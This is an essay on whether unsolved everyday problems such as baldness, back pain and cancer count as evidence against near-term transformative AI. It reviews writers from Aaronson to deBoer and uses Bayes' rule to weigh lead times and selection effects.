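# Unsolved everyday problems as evidence against rapid technological transformation

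## The argument and the people who make it

The everyday-problems argument holds that because many ordinary practical problems remain unsolved, no transformative technology is near. Many people still live with back pain, men still go bald, and teachers still spend their evenings grading exams. Anyone who notices this may reasonably wonder how artificial intelligence (AI) could remake the economy within a few years, as some predict. In the 2000s, academics used forms of the argument against Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that people would transcend biology by about 2045. Essayists now direct it at the companies that build large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

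Any technology that changes economic growth or daily life about as much as the industrial revolution did counts as transformative. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower idea, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Definitions of AGI vary widely. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), gives the typical definition as a system that does any cognitive task better than the best human, and adds that some FAI scholars think AGI already exists on looser definitions. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) gives a looser one, programs that match or exceed humans at most economically valuable tasks. It reports that after updates to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, some technology commentators on X had agreed by the last days of 2025 that AGI was here.

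The singularity is a hypothesised period in which self-reinforcing technical progress becomes too fast to foresee or control. The economist John Quiggin (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, traces the word to discussions between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised it in the 1980s and 1990s, and Kurzweil did so after him. People use the word in at least three senses. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* calls them accelerating change (technology speeds up along a curve), an event horizon (a point past which nobody can predict) and an intelligence explosion (AI that improves itself). Kurzweil bases his case mostly on curves of accelerating technology.

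The argument's strength depends on whether it is about AGI or transformative technology. Someone who accepts the loose definition of AGI and thinks AGI has arrived already has a counterexample to the idea that everyday problems would be solved first, because back pain is still unsolved. The argument works better against a transformative technology, because daily life is part of what such a technology would change. But it then risks being trivial, since unchanged daily life shows only that the transformation has not happened yet, which hardly anyone disputes. A sceptic still has to show that it will not happen soon.

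Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A transformative technology would be powerful enough to solve ordinary practical problems.
2. It would solve at least some of them on the way, well before the transformation itself.
3. Those problems remain unsolved.
4. So no transformative technology is near.

The conclusion follows if "well before" covers at least as long a period as "near". A problem's lead time is the time between its solution and the transformation. A sceptic who says that nothing transformative will come within ten years needs to point to unsolved problems with a lead time of at least ten years. If a cure for baldness would come only two years before the transformation, then the fact that baldness is still uncured in December 2026 rules out a transformation before December 2028, but not one in 2029.

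Few authors write out all four steps. Authors also give different reasons for expecting the everyday problem to be solved first, or for thinking an optimist should worry that it remains unsolved.

### The prerequisite version

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist best known for work on quantum computing, answered Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He gave five reasons for not spending his life on the singularity. The most important, he said, was that there are "vastly easier prerequisite questions" that nobody knows how to answer. This way of thinking comes from his own field, where researchers can state the P versus NP problem (whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check) precisely but have no idea how to settle it. They learn to look for an easier question that they would have to answer anyway. Aaronson proposed doing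 the same with "How can we stop death?" and "How can we build a human-level AI?" He also thought it was honest to hedge about dates. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture, but even their greatest predecessors could not have said how far away the proofs were.

Aaronson raised everyday problems at the end of the essay. He saw progress in transport and energy slowing, millions of people dying for trivial reasons, and technology often powerless against the most basic problems. He suggested that bringing the Enlightenment to the 98% of the world that had not yet had it might be a reasonable first step before uploading brains to computers. He doubted that the singularity was near even if "near" meant before 2300. Pressed for a guess, he put human-level AI many centuries or millennia away, allowing for "black swans", his term for surprises that would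 upset the estimate. Some years later, in *The End of Suffering?*, Aaronson told an anxious student that he expected no singularity in his own lifetime or his grandchildren's, and offered to bet any amount of money that human excrement would still stink when he died. When a reader asked at what odds, he offered even money, then went up to three to one.

The 2008 essay conflates prerequisites, which nobody can skip, with problems that are merely easier or more basic in human terms. Problems of the second kind can stay unsolved indefinitely without delaying other advances. No engineer has to end preventable deaths or regrow hair before training a neural network. Aaronson's reasoning therefore has force only for true prerequisites, and people are bad at identifying those in advance. His own *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026) gives a good example. Many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel,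 Escher, Bach*, including Aaronson, came away believing that intelligence had a lot to do with self-reference, the capacity of a system to represent itself. By September 2026, he wrote, AIs did better than most people on most intellectual tasks whose results can be judged, and their builders had never needed to put self-reference into them. The AIs gained the ability to talk about themselves along with the ability to talk about everything else.

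Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had raised a different objection in the comments under the 2008 essay. He said Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was difficult and far off. A problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know the solution, he argued, however close that solution is. He gave the examples of heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy, which he said looked fifty years off or impossible a century before they were achieved, and still looked that way five years before.

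Aaronson eventually reached much the same diagnosis. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he recalled saying in 2009 that human-level AI might plausibly take thousands of years. He had thought this expressed radical uncertainty, but in practice he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, not on those who predicted that things would stay the same. He added in his own defence that Yudkowsky had not foreseen the route either. Yudkowsky seems to have expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but the advance came from making neural networks bigger.

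### The uneven-progress version

In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which he reposted seven years later, Quiggin mentioned that his review copy had taken six weeks to arrive from its American publisher. His great-grandfather would have waited about as long for a book sent by steamship. Air freight would have cost Quiggin as much as the book itself. Over the century between them, the internet had replaced the telegraph, and Quiggin could download shelves of books in minutes for cents.

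Quiggin argued that people whose lives centre on computers have seen extraordinarily fast change and assume that everyone else has too, while progress elsewhere "has slowed to a crawl". The average American, he wrote, spent more time in the car for shopping and commuting than a generation earlier. A haircut took as long as it had a hundred years before, and so did cooking and serving a restaurant meal. The economist William Baumol had noticed in the 1960s that services progress slowly. Quiggin saw nothing in recent biotechnology to compare with penicillin or the contraceptive pill. Believers in the singularity, he reported, replied that slow cars would not matter once people could upload their brains and transmit them at the speed of light. He found much of this unconvincing, though a new technology can make an old problem irrelevant without solving it.

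In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) compared the technological change in his grandmother's lifetime with that in his own. His grandmother lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics, and in 1924 she became one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. For his own lifetime, Nordmann, born in 1956, listed the information age and the contraceptive pill. He wrote that the moon landings had led to little, that bio- and nanotechnology had not touched his life at all, and that cancer and stroke continued practically unabated.

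Nordmann wanted to show that believers in the singularity extrapolate carelessly, and brain-machine interfaces gave him a clearer example than the family history. People could use them to send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006. If that growth continued, communication by brain signal would match speech by 2020. But this projection ignores the intense concentration needed to send each bit, and removing that need would take far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. Nordmann offered no date of his own, but concluded that the story of the singularity was wrong and that it distracted the public from problems that technology was already causing.

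Nordmann's example of his grandmother is weaker evidence than his example of the brain-machine interface. One reader, Julien Couvreur, commented under the article that the comparison depends on which inventions Nordmann chose to list. Another, posting as TomC, tried to confirm Nordmann's impression from memory and instead came up with dozens of counterexamples from about 1957 onwards, including magnetic resonance imaging, satellite navigation and stents for heart patients. TomC's more damaging point was that a history of accelerating technology would be evidence for a singularity but isn't a necessary condition for one, because a self-improving AI could arrive even after fifty years of slow progress.

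That objection does not apply to Quiggin, who treated the slow haircut as a fact about the economy of 2005 and asked what would happen if the fast sector stopped being small. He described two futures. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things, faster and at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. Or digital methods might take over a growing share of production, as they already had in photography and music, and every activity they took over would then improve at the pace of computing. This had happened in communications, where productivity grew by 4 or 5% a year for decades until, around 1990, technical progress in the digitisable parts jumped to about 70% a year. In his analysis, the outcome depends on how strongly demand for computing responds to its falling price. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out unprecedentedly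 rapid growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

### The missing-results version

The leaders of AI companies have made large promises, and the simplest reply is to ask them to deliver. In March 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described his past decade as a grind to help make superintelligence "to cure cancer or whatever". Within days the programmer Glyph (2025) replied in *A Bigger Database* that cancer is not cured, "QED", and called this his first and possibly strongest argument.

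Glyph went on to argue that biomedical researchers cannot find a therapy by reading papers or simulating drugs on a computer, because the existing data may be wrong and only repeated experiments will reveal it. They have to run expensive tests in cell cultures, then in animals, then in humans. Superintelligence would make no difference, he wrote, since the work is "lab work" and not "lab think". This argument is better than the quip, but it also undercuts it. If experiments set the pace of medicine, cancer would stay uncured for years after a superintelligence arrived, so the lack of a cure today is no evidence about when superintelligence will arrive.

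The fullest recent statement of the argument is Freddie deBoer's *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* (2026). DeBoer, an American essayist, was replying to the writer Katherine Dee, who had declared that the singularity had already happened and mentioned that she was typing on an iPhone while looking at 3D renderings of her unborn children. DeBoer, a new father, pointed out that fetal ultrasound dates from the 1950s and that what counts is how many babies survive. In 1900 about 100 of every 1,000 American infants died before their first birthday. The figure fell to around 30 by 1950 and about 20 by 1970, and is now a little under 6. Almost all of the improvement came before the digital age, from sanitation, antibiotics, pasteurisation and hospital births. DeBoer wrote that a person moved from 1926 to 1976 would find the world nearly unrecognisable, while a person moved from 1976 to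 2026 would soon feel at home.

DeBoer complains that LLMs produce what was already plentiful. In 2022, he argues, nobody was short of text, images or apps; people lacked cheaper energy, housing and better cancer treatments, all of which require rearranging physical matter. His everyday examples are that Claude cannot change a diaper and that he still has to circle the Target parking lot looking for a space. AI "has not cured a single disease", and economic growth remains at about 2% a year, while enthusiasts talk of 20%. He concludes that transformation on a civilisational scale is extraordinarily rare and happened once, between about 1870 and 1970 (a view he takes from the economist Robert Gordon), and that hunger and poverty have only political solutions. He has also bet money on economic normality, and *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* reports the terms.

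DeBoer's figures are good evidence that computing has changed material life less than plumbing and antibiotics did, but they are less useful as a forecast. Infant mortality in particular is a poor test of any new technology, because a rate below 6 per 1,000 cannot fall by another 80. DeBoer anticipates this objection and answers that it "kind of proves the point". The objection does prove that the great gains lie in the past, but it has no bearing on whether AI will bring gains of some other kind.

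In *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) wrote that AI's defenders invite the title's question because they tend to talk about science when the public asks what the technology is good for. "Where are all the receipts?" she asked. Piper granted that AI had obviously made coding and data analysis easier. On science, she began with a widely shared paper by an MIT doctoral student that turned out to be a fraud. It had claimed that researchers with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials than colleagues without it.

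Her colleague Jerusalem Demsas (2026) reports in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* that Piper thinks LLMs are good at tasks whose results someone can verify, while curing cancer involves many tasks whose results are hard to verify. Piper still expects AI to have a transformational impact. She accepts that AI has not cured cancer but does not draw the sceptics' conclusion from it, a consistent position if AI can transform many other fields before oncology.

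Demsas is more hopeful about cancer, partly because early detection greatly improves survival. Five-year survival for breast cancer is nearly 100% when the disease is localised and about a third once it has spread. She also shows how loosely people use the word "cure". It might mean that the disease can never return, or that survivors do as well over five years as people who never had it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has in mind tools that speed up protein prediction and drug discovery, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has in mind models that train successively better models until one can solve nearly anything. Sceptics who say the promise has not been kept ought to specify which of these they mean.

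The pace of new results in mathematics in 2026 changed some minds. Aaronson (2026) wrote *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* on September 15, days after OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. He now thinks the singularity "has already started" and has merely spread very unevenly. He still unloads the dishwasher and clips his toenails, but he does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. He says that if he had seen the news of those weeks twenty years earlier, he would absolutely have agreed that it looked like the beginning of a singularity. He adds that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself was wrong.

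Aaronson is scathing about people who say "wake me up when" AI does a particular thing and then, once it does, choose another. DeBoer uses the same phrase, but he is waiting for faster growth and for cures, and AI has delivered neither, so he has not changed his test. The two men disagree about which evidence counts. Many forecasters on Aaronson's side hardly look at daily life. When the philosopher Michael Huemer concluded that AI was over-hyped, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype* that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling roughly every seven months, and that the number of AI models companies could run was growing 25-fold each year.

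### The two premises that carry the weight

Once it is clear what would count as a solution, hardly anyone will dispute that the problems are unsolved. The argument depends on two other claims.

One assumption behind the argument is that everyday problems are easier than whatever a transformative technology has to accomplish. If that is false, a technology could be powerful enough to change the economy and still fail at back pain. The assumption seems obvious because people judge difficulty by what they find easy, which may not be easy for a machine. Almost anybody can unload a dishwasher and almost nobody could have made headway on Navier–Stokes, yet AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and Aaronson still has to do his own dishes. Some problems that sound humble, like a sore back, may not be easy for people or machines.

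The other claim is that everyday problems would be solved early, far enough ahead of the transformation to serve as a warning. Aaronson, Quiggin, Nordmann and deBoer never say how far ahead that would be. Even the solution to an easy problem can take years to reach people because it needs a clinical trial, a buyer, or an institution willing to trust it. Glyph describes one such delay, the sequence of tests from cell cultures to human trials. If the delays are long, everyday problems will be solved during the transformation or after it, and they would still be unsolved in 2026 whether the transformation was five years away or fifty.

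## How far an unsolved problem should lower the odds

If an everyday problem would be unsolved today however near or far a transformation is, the lack of a solution is no evidence about the date. But if someone would almost certainly have cured baldness by now if a transformation were only five years away, the lack of a cure is strong evidence for a later date. Most problems fall between these two cases, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can show where.

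The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because the event happens once for every four times it doesn't. To revise the odds, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio below 1 lowers them, and the closer it is to zero, the further they fall.

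People often object that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Allen Downey rejects this saying in *Absence of Evidence*, using the example of unicorns. People have explored most of the world's land without seeing one, which counts against unicorns existing. The economics site Econlib approvingly quotes Yudkowsky's short proof that the saying is always false in probability theory. If finding something would make you more confident, failing to find it must make you less confident, because your present confidence is a weighted average of the confidence you would have after each outcome.

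The proof leaves open how much less confident you should be. The philosopher Elliott Sober thought the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" was defensible only if it meant that absence of evidence is typically not very much evidence of absence. In reply, *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) offered another reading, that it is typically not *objective* evidence, because the probabilities behind it lack an objective basis. Both points apply to everyday problems. The effect may be small, and nobody can look up the probability that baldness would still be uncured ten years before a transformation.

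In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Matthew Brewer objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when people had good reason to expect to find some. He argues that scientists who study the deep past rarely have such reason but appeal to absence anyway. He thinks they are right to, because it helps them examine the background assumptions on which their hypothesis depends. The background assumption here is that a world close to a transformation would already have dealt with back pain or baldness, and it deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets.

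### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a transformation within ten years, before she has thought about everyday problems. She then considers one such problem. She thinks there is a 95% chance that it would be unsolved today if no transformation is coming, which leaves a small chance that ordinary luck would have solved it. If a transformation is coming within ten years, she puts the chance that it would be unsolved today at 80%.

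Of 1,000 possible worlds that fit her beliefs, 200 have a transformation coming, and the problem is unsolved in 160 of those. No transformation is coming in the other 800, and the problem is unsolved in 760 of those. She is in one of the 920 worlds where the problem is unsolved, so her probability of a transformation is 160 out of 920, or about 17%, which is less than three percentage points below her original 20%. The odds form gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, which turns odds of 0.25 into 0.21.

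If the figure is 20% instead of 80%, the problem is unsolved in only 40 of the 200 worlds where a transformation is coming. That leaves 800 worlds she could be living in, all with the problem unsolved. Since 40 out of 800 is 5%, the same observation now cuts her forecast by three-quarters.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The starting forecast matters, since someone who begins at 50% ends at 46% or 17%. Changing the 95% has little effect. Raising it to 99% moves the milder result from 17.4% to 16.8%. Sceptics and optimists mainly disagree about whether the chance of still having the problem, with a transformation on the way, is closer to 80% or 20%.

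People rarely state that number, but we can guess it from what they write. Abul Hassan, commenting late on Aaronson's 2008 essay *The Singularity Is Far*, found the singularity hard to believe in while dentists were still filling teeth with amalgam instead of regrowing them with lasers. He reasoned that people still so primitive in something as basic as dentistry would not soon overhaul nearly every aspect of life. That amounts to a figure near 20%. The only reason he gave for expecting regrown teeth to come early was his feeling that dentistry is basic.

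### How lead time sets the number

A problem's lead time largely determines the disputed number. Suppose that a transformation will come within the next ten years and is equally likely at any point in them, and ignore the small chance that ordinary research solves the problem first. A problem with a lead time of two years is then unsolved today unless the transformation is less than two years away, so the chance that it is unsolved is 80%. With a lead time of eight years, the chance is 20%. The two versions of the worked example therefore correspond to lead times of two and eight years.

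| Lead time | Chance the problem is unsolved today if a transformation is coming within ten years | Forecast, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 19% |
| 2 years | 80% | 17% |
| 5 years | 50% | 12% |
| 8 years | 20% | 5% |
| 10 years | 0% | 0% |

An unsolved problem rules out a transformation only in the nearest years. With a two-year lead time, the forecaster can rule out the next two years, and her probability for each later year rises slightly, from 2% to about 2.2%. A problem that will be solved one year before the transformation is almost useless as a warning ten years ahead, because it looks as intractable then as it did a century ahead. A problem that will be solved only after the transformation never gives any warning.

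An unsolved problem also becomes better evidence as a predicted date approaches. Kurzweil's date was about 2045. Even a problem with a ten-year lead time need not be solved until 2035 for him to be right, so it doesn't count against his prediction that the problem is unsolved in 2026. If it were still unsolved in 2040, that would be strong evidence against his prediction.

Often nobody knows the lead time. A forecaster who thinks one year and eight years equally plausible should average the two chances, 90% and 20%, to get 55%. Her forecast of rapid transformation then falls from 20% to about 13%, a significant drop but much smaller than a confident sceptic would want.

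Bram Cohen, a programmer who commented on Aaronson's essay in 2008, came closer than most to an argument about lead time. He remarked that people generally dated the singularity earlier than he expected ubiquitous high-definition videoconferencing, and called this a significant discrepancy. His example was something people could see arrive, and it since has. Anyone who took the lack of good video calls as evidence against a singularity should have counted their spread as evidence for one, and decided beforehand how much it would raise the odds.

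### Three problems are not three pieces of evidence

The forecaster could multiply by the likelihood ratio once each for back pain, baldness and exam grading only if they were separate reasons for doubt. In the milder version of the example, this would multiply her odds by 0.84 cubed, or about 0.6, and lower her forecast from 20% to 13%. In the harsher version, her forecast would fall to roughly a quarter of 1%. Three everyday complaints would then justify near-certainty about the next ten years, which is a reason to suspect that they are not separate evidence.

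Multiplying like this is valid only if the problems are independent under each hypothesis. That is, once you know whether a transformation is coming, learning that baldness is uncured must not change your estimate for back pain. It probably should change it, because the same delays may help explain why many of these problems have lasted. A treatment for either condition has to go through long trials in people, and doctors, patients and schools all take time to trust something new.

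Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that a shared cause, slow testing and adoption, is keeping all three problems unsolved, and that this chance is the same whether or not a transformation is coming. If nothing is holding the solutions back, each problem has a 50% chance of being unsolved with a transformation coming and an 87.5% chance without one. Each problem's overall chances of being unsolved are still 80% and 95%, as in the original example. But the chance that all three are unsolved is now 65% with a transformation coming and about 87% without one. The forecast therefore falls to 16%, while naive multiplication lowered it too far, to 13%.

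Adding more examples does not strengthen the argument. With ten unsolved problems in the same model, the forecast rises back to about 17.5%, because a long list without a single exception is best explained by the shared delay, which is equally likely whether or not rapid transformation is coming. To learn more, a sceptic needs problems that have lasted for unrelated reasons.

### Solved problems leave the list

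The calculation so far assumes that the forecaster picked her problem first and then checked whether anyone had solved it. People who make the everyday-problems argument usually start by looking for problems that are still unsolved. Any example found this way is certain to be unsolved whether or not a transformation is coming, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing examples based on the conclusion.

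Brian Wang, another commenter in 2008, saw the same thing happening to whole fields. He wrote that whatever works in AI or nanotechnology gets a new name, so only the failures keep the old one. A commenter called ScentOfViolets wrote that people's expectations change too. Teenagers had music players that would have amazed an earlier generation, but they were impatient for thinner ones. ScentOfViolets expected that if technology could heal broken bones in hours, people would be similarly impatient with it within a couple of years.

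Obesity was on the list of unsolved problems until very recently. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (Wilding, Batterham and colleagues, 2021) reported a trial of semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug that imitates an appetite-reducing gut hormone. The drug's maker, Novo Nordisk, funded the trial. The paper's abstract still described obesity as a global challenge "with few pharmacologic options". The researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of 1,961 adults without diabetes to a weekly injection of the drug and the rest to a placebo, and both groups also made lifestyle changes. After 68 weeks, average weight had fallen 14.9% in the semaglutide group and 2.4% in the placebo group (HealthDay, 2021).

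Later drugs produce greater weight loss. AJMC (2026) describes a review of 26 trials that put average weight loss at 13.9% for injected semaglutide and 17.8% for Eli Lilly's rival drug, tirzepatide. Lilly's experimental drug retatrutide imitates three hormones. According to the American Diabetes Association's *Breakthrough Studies Demonstrate Effectiveness of the First Triple-Hormone Therapy* (2026), people on the highest dose in a trial with 2,339 participants lost an average of 28.3% of their weight in 80 weeks, and 65.3% of them ended below the threshold for obesity. The 28.3% figure estimates the effect for people who stay on the drug. *From Oxyntomodulin to Retatrutide* also reports a stricter estimate of 25.0%, against 3.9% for placebo, which counts people whether or not they kept taking it. Retatrutide is not on sale yet. According to Eli Lilly's *Lilly's triple agonist, retatrutide,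 successful in two additional Phase 3 obesity trials* (2026), the company plans to apply for American approval in early 2027.

Americans have taken up GLP-1 drugs quickly. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) found that 11% of adults were taking one to lose weight, up from 3% in 2024, and that 15% had done so at some point. KFF's *1 in 8 Adults Say They Are Currently Taking a GLP-1 Drug* (2025) found that 12% were taking one for any reason, including diabetes. Gallup estimates that the adult obesity rate fell from a record 39.9% in 2022 to 36.8% in 2026. It relies on self-reported height and weight, which probably makes both rates too low, and the timing alone cannot prove that the drugs caused the fall.

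The complaint that medicine has no good answer to obesity was fair enough in 2020 but would sound odd now. A strict sceptic could keep obesity on the list, because more than a third of American adults still have it. But someone choosing examples today would probably replace it with another unsolved problem, so the new list would again consist entirely of failures.

The success of these weight-loss injections showed that hormones affecting appetite were a good target, but very little about the general pace of technology. It didn't bring a cure for baldness visibly closer, and few people would take it as a sign that the economy was about to change radically.

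That is awkward for the everyday-problems argument, because under Bayes' rule, if an unsolved problem lowers the odds, a solved one must raise them. If the forecaster who starts at 20% and uses the milder numbers had found the problem solved, she would have compared a 20% chance with a 5% chance, a likelihood ratio of 4, and her forecast should have risen to 50%. With the harsher numbers, it should have risen to 80%. A sceptic who would not have moved nearly that far on hearing about semaglutide cannot have believed either set of numbers about obesity, so for that sceptic the lack of a treatment before 2021 was weak evidence too.

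A sceptic can avoid the selection effect by fixing the list in advance and counting successes as well as failures. A commenter called "null" wrote one such list in 2008, which included machines that beat the best people at chess, translate better than people, outscore the average high-school student on the SAT (the American college entrance test), and settle P versus NP. A computer had already beaten the world chess champion by then, and machines have since done most of the rest, though P versus NP is still open. The list leans heavily towards computing, and a smaller share of a list of household complaints from the same year would have been solved. Either list would be fairer evidence than three failures picked in 2026.

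### The reply that everything looks distant until it arrives

Yudkowsky developed his 2008 objection to Aaronson at length in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that people who cannot see how to do something tend to say it is fifty years away, and say so with equal conviction whether it is fifty years away or two. His examples include Wilbur Wright on powered flight and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible and three years later oversaw the first one.

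Aaronson had disputed the atomic example in 2008. He replied that physicists in the 1930s quickly understood what was feasible and knew that a bomb would require turning a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory, but could not foresee that the United States would enter the war and do it. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, wrote, citing a biography of the physicist Leo Szilard, that most physicists thought chain reactions impossible as late as 1939. If Yudkowsky and Vassar have the history right, even the people closest to the work could badly misjudge what it would achieve within a few years.

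But Yudkowsky's examples have their own selection effect, since they are all inventions that arrived. Plenty of technologies looked fifty years away and still do, and nobody cites them as failures of foresight. Finding the likelihood ratio requires knowing how often experts call a technology distant when it is near, and how often they do so when it is distant. If the figures were 90% and 95%, hearing "fifty years" should lower a 20% probability that the technology is near to 19%. Yudkowsky would probably accept something like this. He grants that people who said powered flight was decades away had once been right, and that a prediction of fifty years is no sign that the technology will arrive in two.

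A reader of the 2017 essay illustrated the point with a 20-sided die. If you keep rolling until you get a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. But this holds only if you know how many sides the die has. If you think it's equally likely to have 20 sides or 100, then after 20 rolls without a 1, the chance that it has 20 falls from 50% to about 30%. A long run of failure is therefore some evidence that the task is hard, as follows from Yudkowsky's own proof about absent evidence.

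How much an unsolved problem should lower the odds depends partly on what sort of problem AI is. Yudkowsky wrote of "AI's key", and Aaronson answered that he saw AI as more like cancer or climate change, with "a million little keys" that open doors onto more locked doors. If Aaronson was right, there should be many partial successes, and their absence would be informative. If AI needs only one missing idea, there might be no warning. But even if Aaronson was right, the partial successes wouldn't necessarily include a cure for baldness.

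At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and another named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within a few months, a new method had raised the score on Winograd schemas from between 50 and 60% to about 70%, so the prediction still held, but by a smaller margin.

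He also pointed to a survey of researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. One group was asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. Another group, asked the same about every *task*, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Readers of the essay noted that the first group had already been asked to date the automation of several particular jobs, and may have felt bound to put "all occupations" later still, which could explain some of the gap. Either way, answers that differ by 77 years depending on how the question is asked contain little information about the date.

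All this weakens the evidence that a transformation is far off, because researchers who hesitate to say what is impossible in two years are poorly placed to say what a world ten years from a transformation would already have solved. But it isn't evidence that a transformation is close, since anyone who is sure of that lacks the same knowledge. Yudkowsky wrote that neither he nor anybody else could predict the timing in detail.

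Yudkowsky's reply can only move the likelihood ratio back towards 1, which moves the forecaster in the worked example back towards the 20% she started with. Raising her forecast above 20% takes a separate argument that transformation is near. William Newman offered one in 2008, in a comment under Aaronson's essay. He reasoned that computers with roughly the raw power of a human brain might become affordable within a decade, and that since the industrial revolution workable designs had usually followed the necessary hardware within another decade. That points to about 2028, though the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power could be wrong, and so could Newman's rule about designs.

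## Why easy problems are not always solved first

A sceptic who thinks that a world close to a technological transformation would already have cured baldness is assuming that curing baldness is easier than achieving the transformation. But a problem can be easy in one sense and very hard in another.

Some problems are easy to state. Anyone can understand wanting a back that doesn't hurt, and a schoolchild can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Other problems are easy for a person, such as folding a shirt or carrying a full cup across a room. Some are easy for technology, meaning that a reliable method exists or engineers can see how to find one. A cheap calculator can instantly multiply two twelve-digit numbers, which nearly everyone would find hard. A few doses of vaccine can make a child immune to polio, which no one can achieve through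 effort alone.

People who make the everyday-problems argument often switch between these meanings of "easy". Baldness and back pain are easy to describe, but no one can cure either by effort. Teachers can grade exams, though many find it tedious. The argument works only if all three problems are easy for technology to solve, or at least easier than remaking an economy. A short description of a problem doesn't show that, and neither does the fact that people do the job every day.

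### Nelson's question about the Moon

In 1977, the American economist Richard Nelson published *The Moon and the Ghetto*. He asked why a country that could put a man on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city districts.

The everyday-problems argument also contrasts spectacular technology with ordinary failure, but Nelson accepted both as facts and asked what made the two problems different. Anyone who cited the slums in 1968 as a reason to doubt that astronauts would soon reach the Moon would have been proved wrong the next year. The Moon landing was not a transformative technology, but it was a very hard problem that engineers solved before many more ordinary ones.

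Nelson's answer in 1977 was mostly about how governments analyse problems. Economists, policy experts and technologists each described a social problem in their own terms and challenged one another's descriptions. They also confused disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. NASA, by contrast, did not have to argue about what counted as reaching the Moon. For the harder cases, Nelson recommended open-minded discussion and a series of experiments.

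Nelson worked for decades on the puzzle of why people solve some problems and not others. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, Nelson (2002) first considered money. Drug companies see little profit in treating the diseases of poor tropical countries, and governments fund some kinds of research much more than others. But he did not think money explained enough, because many wants go unmet even though anyone who worked out how to meet them would profit. Money also fails to explain why, as he noted, doctors had cures for Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but not for breast or prostate cancer.

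His own tentative explanation was that know-how advances fastest where people can run well-defined experiments and get sharp, reliable feedback. Aircraft designers had wind tunnels and chemical engineers had pilot plants, so they could test a change without building the whole thing. Each result also taught them something about the underlying science, which helped them decide what to try next. This works only if a design that succeeds in the laboratory also succeeds outside it and other people can repeat the result.

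Teaching was Nelson's main example of a field that lacks these advantages. Researchers have often reported that a method worked in an experimental school, but other schools then struggled to reproduce the success. Nobody could specify what the successful teachers had done, the other schools had different pupils, and the lasting effects of a new method may take years to appear.

Nelson compared two findings. One was that sailors got scurvy because their diet lacked a certain class of food. Nobody yet knew about vitamins, but lime juice is a well-defined substance, and almost anyone can drink it when told to. The other, from an American report on how people learn, was that pupils arrive with their own ideas about how the world works. Unless a teacher engages with those ideas, pupils may learn new material for a test and then go back to what they believed before. This is useful to know, but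 a teacher still has to work out what to do with thirty particular children. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), Nelson still saw little progress in how people educate children.

### Three rules for a technological fix

Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, condensed this line of thought into three rules, which they published in the journal *Nature* in December 2008. They wanted to help governments tell which social problems research could solve fairly soon. As Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them, the rules are:

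1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by relatively unambiguous, uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

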